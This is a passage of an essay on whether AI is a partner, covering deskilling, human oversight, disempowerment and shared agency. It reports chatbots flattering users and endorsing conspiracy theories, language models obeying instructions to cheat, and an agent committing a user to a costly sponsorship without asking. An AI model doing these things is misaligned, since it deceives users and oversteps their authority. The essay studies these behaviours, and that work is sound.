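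The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was the first to suggest that using AI might make doctors worse at something that matters to patients.

But the researchers used past records and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists the season and the mix of patients as possibilities. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to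 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which suggests that any extra misses were mostly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to settle the matter.

A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

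| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For both groups, the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall in the odds as large as the Polish one.

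The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, also used different measures, so both could be right if AI mainly made doctors worse at spotting tiny growths. For now, loss of skill is a reasonable worry in this field but not an established effect.

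### Ways to restore checking

Optimists reply that designers and employers can fix poor oversight. Mitchell and colleagues agree that it is possible, provided companies treat the overseer's attention as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their many proposals include the following:

- The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor her judgment.
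- At important moments the system asks her what assumption her approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it for review as a whole, instead of interrupting her at every step.
- Employers have staff do the task regularly without AI, and give them breaks and changes of duty.
- The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval.
- Supervisors plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether she catches them.

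If an agent makes one serious mistake in 1,000 actions and an employee reviews 50 actions a day, she will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. Planting one mistake a day for her to find would give her far more practice and show when her attention was slipping. It would also be a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use employees' scores to decide whom to dismiss.

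They did not test these remedies, but there is some evidence for the ones that make people think first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary AI explanations with "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people either decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that competes for customers has little reason to sell them. People who already enjoyed hard thinking also benefited most.

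Shaw and Nave's third experiment supports using feedback and rewards. Participants who received both rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice (7.8% of it, compared with 12.4% without them). They received the two together, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback is also hard to provide at work, because an employer who knew at once which answers were wrong would have little need for anyone to check them. Planting known errors among the answers is one way round this.

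The case for practice without AI is weaker. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after an analysis found more errors in manual flying. This shows that a cautious industry takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the remedy works. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. The effect depended on supervision, so the conditions in which people use a tool seem to matter.

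The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this remedy. The doctors there had plenty of practice without AI, since the software was off for almost half of the examinations counted after its introduction. If the fall in their detection rate was real and AI caused it, this practice did not prevent it. Perhaps practice helps only when people find out what they missed, and doctors working without AI ordinarily do not.

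Mitchell and colleagues also disagree with people who think no special effort is necessary. They doubt that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts as she watches, and its abilities change faster than she can learn its faults. Better training may one day make oversight unnecessary, but companies and laws rely on human overseers now, and the ratings people give agents are a poor guide to safety if the raters have stopped paying attention.

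### What would settle the question

An experiment on calibration would have to vary how reliable the agent is and measure whether people check it more when it is less reliable. Researchers could give benefits officers an agent that was wrong in 1%, 10% or 30% of cases, without telling them which, and have them use it for several months. If the officers approved nearly everything at every error rate, the critics would be right about them. If they rejected more decisions as the error rate rose, and most of the decisions they rejected were wrong, advocates of partnership would have the evidence they need.

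*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares different prompts for people reviewing AI-generated plans. It records both how accurate their feedback was and how often they changed their minds. The accuracy measure matters because, as with doctors who overrule their software, a count of rejections alone would not show which ones were right.

To test whether working with AI erodes doctors' skill, a hospital group could randomly assign doctors to work with AI, without it, or with it plus regular unaided practice in which they learned what they had missed. After a year, all would work without AI for a month. The trial would need many more than the 13 or 19 doctors in the studies so far, because detection rates vary so much between doctors. Before the Norwegian trial introduced its software, the rates of its six experienced doctors ranged from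 12% to 37%.

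## Whether the values behind a choice stay the person's own

A later examination can show that a doctor missed a growth, but not whether a woman should forgive her brother or take a lower-paid job that leaves more time for her children. The answer depends partly on her values, and an adviser that changes them may leave her content with a choice she would once have rejected. Advocates of partnership propose leaving people to set the goals, but this protects people less if the machine also influences those goals.

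### Situational disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to define this danger precisely enough to look for it in real conversations. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

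Their example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, so she decides on false information. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but the chatbot might pressure her, without her noticing, to accept that economic needs should come first. Or she might keep her facts and values but, short of time, ask the chatbot to write her comment to the planners and send one that does not express her position. The same would apply if the chatbot turned a supporter of the development against it.

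The definition leaves out much that critics of AI complain about. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she still knows where she is and goes where she wants. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on that judgment. They don't count deference by itself, since children reasonably defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone's authority. A patient who follows her doctor's advice is disempowered only if the advice misleads her or leads her away from what she wants.

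This limit is sensible, because without it every useful tool would count as a threat. But applying the definition requires knowing what someone's own values are. Sharma and colleagues define values as lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for herself. Suppose the woman had always put jobs first, and a chatbot told her things about the forest that moved her to oppose the development. She may have discovered a value she already had or acquired one from the chatbot, and the definition provides no way to tell which.

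### A week of conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their definition to 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A user's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured each conversation's potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, rating each of the three as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential is mild if a user occasionally asks for the chatbot's moral opinion, and severe if she says she trusts only its ethical guidance.

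Severe potential for distorting beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. The table uses rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential in which the user also showed signs that the distortion had happened.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
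| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The overall rates are low partly because many people use Claude for work that hardly involves values. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. Users asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to say to an ex, and Claude often judged the partner's character or wrote a message ready to send.

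A man who asks for help with an apology and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what he meant, so these findings do not mean that 8% of the people who asked about their relationships came to harm. Stronger evidence of actual distortion comes from users who sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and ended relationships because of them.

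Even these signs are imperfect. A user may regret a message only because it was badly received, and might have been proud of the same words if her boyfriend had replied warmly. But many people who regret something won't return to tell the chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. They found nobody in the main sample whose value judgments had visibly been distorted, but their method could hardly have found the most worrying case, a person who had fully adopted a chatbot's values, because that person would have nothing to complain about.

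Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of the ratings in a test set fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale had only four levels, and a "mild" rating counted as agreeing with a "moderate" one. When users made the chatbot call them "Master", Opus sometimes misclassified them as submitting to the chatbot. Anthropic did publish findings that reflect badly on Claude, which is some reassurance. But a model that doesn't recognize its own flattery while talking to a user may also miss it when rating a transcript.

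### When users like it

Users, who can rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, whether in their beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic, approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made value judgments that were not their own, but stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

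People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they probably rate conversations that stand out. The pattern still matters because companies use ratings to train their models. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering of two replies. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but nobody knows whether this was because the chatbot changed, its users changed, or people chose different conversations to rate.

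Most of these users were asking to be told what to do, and some may simply have liked a chatbot that told them. An experiment can separate this preference from the effect of the chatbot's answer. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues released such experiments in October 2025. They first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

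In one of two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They also thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again.

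Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the ratings on Claude.ai, but the study measured only intentions after a single conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologized. Part of the gap may also be due to the other chatbot, which could have made people more conciliatory than they would have been alone. The flattered participants may have cared about their friends as much as before and still believed that people should apologize when they are wrong, but become surer that they themselves weren't wrong.

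### Experts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts hold on to their own judgment when they work with an AI. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

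The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring a farm's yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip determined which option each participant's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to distort the data, and to concede if the evidence was clearly against that option.

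Participants matched the agent's coin flip in 86% of decisions, while someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. The rate was 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for how to weight the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to cover, according to OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*. Participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

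The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it didn't. The main analysis put the difference at 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the most common one. This calculation was not part of the registered plan. If the result holds up, an agent can strongly influence a recommendation by settling how the analyst measures things, which is a form of agenda control.

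Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that nobody guessed that the agent's opinions had been fixed in advance.

The 15% figure sounds worse than it is, because an analyst who has to justify a method gives the reasons for it and seldom says who first suggested them. A doctor explaining a prescription would cite the research and leave out the colleague who told her about it. But anyone who relies on the analyst's signature as proof of independent judgment would want to know that the reasons came from a machine that would have generated an equally good case for the opposite.

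### How much the trial proves

The agents were told to take a side, and an ordinary agent might push people less. The participants worked with invented data about farming, which was not their specialty, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

A more basic objection is that both options were reasonable. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms loses little by accepting a good suggestion and saving her attention for something else, and she may even gain. Participants who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the 11 analysts who chose to work without AI. Three of the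 50 who used the agent made serious errors, as did six of the 11 who didn't. The second group was less experienced, though, so the agent may not explain the difference.

The objection applies to the participants who had no opinion, but it is less convincing for those who had one and gave it up, because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick reports that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions.

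A preference for a statistical method is also very different from a conviction about forests. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) observes that such decisions often come down to the expert's experience and values, and one of the four decisions in the trial clearly did. Participants had to decide whether to estimate the programme's effect on all the farms in the cooperative or only on those that had enrolled, which depends partly on whom the programme is supposed to help. But none of them had much at stake, and people may defend their religion or their marriage more stubbornly than a measure of crop yield. The trial is good evidence that an agent can determine choices people have not thought much about, but little evidence that it can change what they care about most.

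### Letting a machine do the cheating

People can also act against their values when nobody has argued with them. Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 studies of this in *Nature* in September 2025, with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people watched a die roll and reported the number, earning more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves.

Other participants had a machine report for them. Some wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2", and about three-quarters of these stayed honest. Some picked the data from which the machine would learn how to report, and fewer of these stayed honest. Others set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and only 12% to 16% of them chose honesty. People who turn a dial towards profit can get false reports from the machine without spelling out the lie, which they would have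 to do if they wrote a dishonest rule.

In later studies, participants gave instructions in ordinary language to either a person or a language model. They did not always ask the model to cheat more than the person, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

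It is unclear whether the participants who turned the dial were betraying their values or acting on them. Perhaps most people dislike lying, and the dial let them forget they were doing it. Or perhaps they dislike only the feeling of lying and were glad to get the money without it. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, they would be disempowered only in the first case. Researchers could test this by showing each participant the false numbers the machine reported for her and asking whether she wanted to correct them and return the money.

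Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people stay in charge as long as they set the goal. The participants set the goal themselves but behaved worse than when they did the whole task.

### When choices become more alike

A single analyst who adopts an agent's preference affects one report. If thousands of analysts use the same model, their reports may agree only because they share that model. OBOZ.UA reports the researchers' warning that teams using models with the same leanings could reach conclusions that look independent but aren't.

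Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly between two options on each of the four farm decisions. Two of them would then agree on any one decision half the time, and on all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If everyone's agent favoured the same options and each analyst followed it 86% of the time, two analysts would agree on any one decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²) and on all four about 33% of the time. A reader who found that two teams had made the same four choices might take this as confirmation, even though most of such agreement would result from the agents favouring the same options.

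The example assumes that the decisions are independent and that an ordinary agent is as persuasive as one told to persuade. It also assumes that all the agents favor the same options, which is realistic if they run on the same model. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran an agent with no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial itself, coin flips gave participants' agents different preferences, which prevented the uniformity that normal use might produce.

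Sameness does harm when everyone shares the same mistake or when a group needs different ideas. It can also be an improvement. If every analyst stopped using a faulty method, their work would become more alike and better. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that when writers received story ideas from a language model, readers considered their stories more creative, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without help. There is also informal evidence from business. In the newspaper column *AI can boost your business — or quietly make it worse*, Kim, a professor of technology management at the South Korean university KAIST, describes a salesman whose clients run his material through AI before meetings and so tend to raise similar points.

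### Back into the training data

The similarity could grow if people's changed behaviour then trained the next model. This would take four steps:

1. A model has consistent preferences.
2. People adopt them.
3. What people write, choose and approve changes as a result, and developers use it as training data.
4. The next model has the same preferences more strongly.

The Anthropic trial supports the first two steps for one kind of task. For the third, developers are known to train models on text from the internet and on users' ratings, but it is hard to say how much of this data AI has already influenced. Filtering out machine-written text would not solve the problem, because when an analyst adopts an agent's reasoning and writes it up in her own words, the text is human-written.

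The closest thing to a test of the fourth step is a series of experiments that Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published in 2024. They showed people groups of faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. People chose "sad" 53% of the time, and an algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more likely to say "sad" themselves. So a machine can amplify a small human bias and pass it on to other people, at least in a laboratory task with an algorithm built for the purpose.

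Other researchers have trained successive language models, each on the output of earlier ones, and found that unusual material gradually disappears. Later work found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this. Nobody has followed all four steps with a widely used chatbot and its users, and developers might interrupt them by training models to present several options. For now the full loop is a reasonable conjecture, and the evidence for its parts comes from very different tasks.

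### What users report

In a 2026 ethnography (a close study of people in their own setting), however, 51 people who used AI every day reported gains in agency. A person who finally understands a tenancy agreement, for example, or finishes an application she had put off for months, can do more of what she wants. The participants' testimony deserves weight because they know what they were trying to do, while a researcher reading a transcript mostly has to guess.

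Similarly, Anthropic's data indicate that in a typical programming session with Claude, people make most of the decisions about what to do and the model makes most of the decisions about how to do it. This is close to the division of labour that Licklider recommended.

But people can gain agency while losing autonomy, since a chatbot may have supplied the goals they pursue so effectively. People also seem to be poor judges of how much an agent has influenced them. OBOZ.UA reports that in the farm trial, the agent influenced participants who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who said the agent played the leading role. Daily users are also a self-selected group, since people who felt that a chatbot was taking over their lives might have stopped using it.

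Users also may not notice when an agent serves them poorly. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. In some runs, a coin flip decided whether an employee got a stronger or weaker model. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through the stronger model and $38 through the weaker one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the employees with weaker agents didn't realize they were losing out. This example concerns money rather than values, but if people can't tell that an agent has cost them $27, their reports may not reveal subtler effects either.

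Separating "what" from "how" also protects a person's values less than it seems to. The four choices like the one between yield per hectare and yield per dollar largely determined what the analysts recommended, even though such a choice could easily be mistaken for a question of how to do the analysis.

### Friends, books and experts

As advocates of partnership point out, people have always let others influence their goals. Others shape their values too, and most people are grateful for some of what they took from parents, teachers, novels and friends. People are also bad at keeping track of where their opinions came from. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. The analysts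 who left Claude out of their explanations behaved much as experts did before chatbots.

This is a strong argument against treating all influence by AI as a loss of autonomy. It also exposes a gap in the evidence, because the farm trial had no group that worked with a human colleague who argued for a randomly chosen option. People might have followed a confident colleague just as often, and the 86% may reflect how little they cared about the choice.

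Advice from a chatbot differs from advice from a friend. A friend who advises a woman to leave her husband has her own opinions, may lose the friendship if she is wrong, and is one of several people the woman could ask. They will probably disagree, so the woman has to decide for herself. A chatbot is available at any hour, can draft the message to the husband, may agree with whatever she already suspects, and is used by millions of other people.

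These differences depend partly on how people use AI. The Times of Israel's *ChatGPT was on my medical team*, a blog post by a researcher on algorithmic bias, describes how she decided in September 2026 to have her ovaries removed. Her sister, a doctor, and a leading gynaecologist both thought surgery was necessary. She went through her results with ChatGPT repeatedly, and its interpretation differed from her sister's, which left her feeling lost. The next morning she consulted the family doctor who had known her for years, and then decided. She used ChatGPT alongside her other advisers, and its disagreement with her sister gave her a reason to consult one more. A patient with no doctor in the family and no time to find one might have had only the chatbot to consult.

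### Learning or takeover

People change their minds for both good and bad reasons, so when a chatbot changes someone's mind, she may not have learned anything. Asking her to give reasons for her new view is too weak a test of whether she has learned something or the chatbot's judgment has replaced her own. In the farm trial, most participants could give reasons, but many of those reasons came from the agent.

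A good test of whether a person's values are still their own is whether they can use what they took from the machine without its help. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 software developers did programming work with or without AI. Those who had AI help understood the work less well afterwards, except when they had used it to get explanations instead of handing it the task. Someone who has learned a moral argument from a machine should likewise be able to apply it to a new case and notice where it fails.

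The ability to reject some of the advice matters too. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers gave half of a group of small-business owners in Kenya a chatbot for business advice. On average, it made no significant difference to sales or profits, but results improved by more than 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell by roughly 10% for those who had been struggling. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The successful owners picked out what suited their circumstances, while the others tended to follow generic suggestions. To filter advice this way, a person must already know something about her own situation. It is doubtful how far this carries over to values, because she has no sales figures from which to learn that she filtered badly.

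The philosopher John Christman proposed a test based on how a person came to hold a value. Roughly, a desire is her own if she would not have resisted the process that produced it, had she paid attention to that process and thought about it clearly. A woman who came to love a forest through walks with a friend would probably be happy to learn how it happened. If she learned that a chatbot had argued for the forest because of a coin flip, she might want to think again. She might also decide that the argument was good regardless of its source, in which case the view is hers.

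Researchers could turn Christman's test into an experiment. They would first record what participants care about, using decisions that matter to them, such as how to divide their time between work and an ailing parent. They would then randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for one option, a chatbot that makes the best case for each option, a human adviser who argues for one option, or no adviser. Afterwards they would tell everyone how the advice had been chosen, present the strongest case for the other side, and let people revise their decisions. They would ask again three months later.

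If people with the one-sided chatbot mostly dropped their new views once they knew it was one-sided, it had been deciding for them. If they kept those views, could defend them against the other side and still held them three months later, they had probably learned something. If the human adviser moved people just as far and they reversed just as quickly, the problem would be one-sided advice in general, and a chatbot would be dangerous mainly because so many people consult the same one. The researchers would also need to record how long each person spent with their adviser, since a chatbot could sway people more than a human adviser does just by talking for longer.

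## Whether a machine can be a partner

An adviser, a novel or an advertisement can change what someone values without being her partner. People who call an AI system a partner therefore need to say what else it does. Philosophers have worked out conditions for acting together, and biologists call a relationship mutualism only if both sides gain from it. An AI agent might pass only one of these tests.

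### What acting together requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle. In one case, people scattered around a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. In the other, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers are acting together, although an observer might see no difference. According to Searle, this is because the dancers intend to do something as a group.

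The American philosopher Michael Bratman gave a fuller account in a 1992 paper on what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features:

- Mutual responsiveness: each partner adjusts to what the other does and intends.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together.
- Commitment to mutual support: each is ready to help the other play their part.

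Bratman also requires the partners to intend that their detailed plans fit together. Two people who agree to paint a house don't share an intention if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. But they can have different reasons for painting it, just as politicians from rival parties can pass a law together while rejecting each other's motives.

### Planning a party with an agent

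Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to help organize her father's seventieth birthday party. Mutual responsiveness is the condition the agent comes closest to meeting. If she mentions that an aunt uses a wheelchair, the agent can drop the upstairs restaurant, and if it reports that the hall is free only on Sunday, she can change the date. But *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) argues that stable collaboration also depends on common ground and on who has to repair misunderstandings. If she has to notice and correct every misunderstanding, she is doing most of the adjusting.

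Commitment is harder to establish. The agent may seem committed because it works for hours and resumes the next day, but *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) explains that joint commitment also requires partners to put aside personal goals that might interfere, and the agent has no obvious personal goals. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a joint commitment also entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not doing their part. If the woman lost interest and cancelled the party, she might owe her sister an apology for the wasted work, but few people would think she owed the agent one.

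As Hoffman notes, Bratman's condition of mutual support requires only a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstances. Bratman imagined two singers who intend to sing a duet but would not help each other if one got stuck. An agent that tells the party's host she forgot to invite her uncle gives more help than these singers would. The host supports the agent too, when she gives it a password or explains who is not speaking to whom. She does this for the sake of the party, not the agent, but Bratman's condition doesn't require her to care about her partner's welfare.

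The requirement that plans fit together is harder for a machine to meet. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A human assistant who wanted her plans to fit his would have asked him about the price before agreeing to it.

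Yao thinks current agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They respond to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of long tasks, so people supervise them less, as they would a competent colleague. But Yao thinks the agents lack the kind of commitments that real cooperation needs.

Whether this matters is disputed. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) concludes that AI can be an effective functional collaborator but not an authentic one, because human partners recognize each other as conscious. Bratman's conditions do not include consciousness, so this is an extra requirement, and nobody knows how to check whether a machine meets it. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025) describes creative work with AI "teammates", such as a critic that challenges the user's assumptions, and argues that the results of a collaboration matter more than the nature of the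 collaborator.

That seems right for designing a poster, but it is less convincing when something goes wrong. A colleague who had promised $31,000 of Heyneman's money could apologize and help repay it, but an agent could offer only the words of an apology.

In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) suggest a category between using a tool and acting with a partner. They discuss whether future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions. A small child helping to bake a cake is in a similar position. She stirs when asked and may notice that the bowl is slipping, but her father keeps track of the recipe and is responsible for the oven. A good AI agent already seems to fit this description, although it can do things a child can't, such as agree to a corporate sponsorship overnight.

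### What a machine could gain

In biology, an organism gains from a relationship that helps it survive or reproduce, whether or not it feels anything. Wheat has spread across much of the world because people like to eat it, and a biologist can count that as a gain for wheat. An AI model might gain in the same way, because companies tend to keep running the models that people use. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

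But wheat at least grows its own seeds, whereas a company makes every copy of a model and decides when to stop. There is also no evidence that running on more computers benefits a model in any way that should matter to its users. The measurable gains are money and data, which go to people.

The developer is a more plausible second party than the machine. A subscriber pays the developer for help, which is ordinary trade and often benefits both. If the service is free, advertisers may also gain, and when people use it at work, their employer may keep most of the savings. But someone who downloads a free model and runs it on her own computer may give the developer nothing. Her relationship with the model then has no obvious second party, so it is closer to owning a tool than to symbiosis.

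If the developer is the second party, its motives matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an activity may not count as shared if one participant takes part mainly to control another. So if a company runs a shopping agent to steer a user towards its own goods, the agent may not be part of a partnership, even if it responds smoothly to everything she says.

### Smartphones as parasites

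The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks applied biological ideas to smartphones in a 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, responding to the claim that a phone can be part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook served only Otto, but Brown and Brooks point out, in a passage that Downes quotes, that what a phone does partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it and its software.

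RNZ's *Are smartphones extensions of our mind?* (2025) reports that Brown compares phones to head lice, ticks, fleas and tapeworms, and that technology companies and advertisers benefit at users' expense. The claim is milder in Australian National University's *Smartphones*, which says users resemble the hosts of parasites "at least some of the time" and reports that Brown asks whether the relationship can become mutually beneficial again.

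Cleaner fish show how animals keep such a relationship mutual. These small fish eat parasites off larger ones, but they sometimes cheat by biting off healthy mucus. The larger fish can feel the bite and chase the cheat away or go to another cleaner. Brown says that hosts must be able both to detect exploitation and to respond to it. Phone users often can't detect it because much of it is hidden, and they find it hard to respond because they have handed memory and navigation over to the phone. She told the university's magazine, ANU Reporter, that the lack of friction that makes phones useful also makes it possible to exploit their users.

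In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice cannot reliably fix the problem, because companies know far more than users do. They want collective limits, such as Australia's ban on social media for children and restrictions on addictive features and on the collection and sale of personal data.

An experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues supports part of this. American college students wanted an average of about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it. But they would have paid about $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. Many of them apparently used the app because others did, and no student could change that alone. The result concerns only one of the many kinds of app on a phone.

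### Part of the mind and a parasite too

The best reply to Brown and Brooks is that a phone could be part of someone's mind and still serve somebody else. Suppose a company supplied Otto's notebook and slipped advertisements in among his notes. The notebook might still work as his memory, and the company would then be tampering with that memory. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) observes that whether devices are proper parts of a person may affect how we design them and how the law protects them. On this view, the company is the parasite, and its exploitation of the user is a reason to protect phones more strictly.

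Brown and Brooks can answer that Otto should stop trusting the notebook once he learns about the advertisements. If he did, he would no longer automatically endorse what he read there, so the notebook would lose one of the features that made it count as part of his mind. This answer works only for users who find out, and Brown complains that most exploitation stays hidden.

Another reply is that a parasite leaves its host worse off overall, whereas the benefit of a phone that can call an ambulance may outweigh the harm of many evenings of bad videos. This is a good reason to judge each app separately, but a weaker defence of any particular app, because an exchange can benefit both sides and still be unfair. If the party agent saves the woman six hours but books a restaurant that costs $200 more because it pays the developer a commission, she may be glad she used the agent and still have been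 cheated. A mutualism can therefore fall short of a partnership, because partners in a joint activity can also demand a fair share.

### The case for calling it a tool

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long urged designers to build powerful tools instead of imitation teammates. He argues that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

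Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson also object to the word "collaboration". *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a summary from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, explains that collaborators are supposed to have similar status, with comparable abilities to act intentionally and take moral responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one person always chooses those goals, and that person's interests may differ from the user's. At work, AI mainly extends capital rather than labour. If warehouse staff asked for a slower pace, a human colleague might support them, but an AI "co-worker" would follow the settings their employer chose.

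The word "partner" also suggests that both sides are free to leave. The agent has no say in whether the partnership continues, and a company can switch it off or change its behaviour overnight. A worker whose employer requires her to use the agent has very little say, since she may have to leave her job to get away from it.

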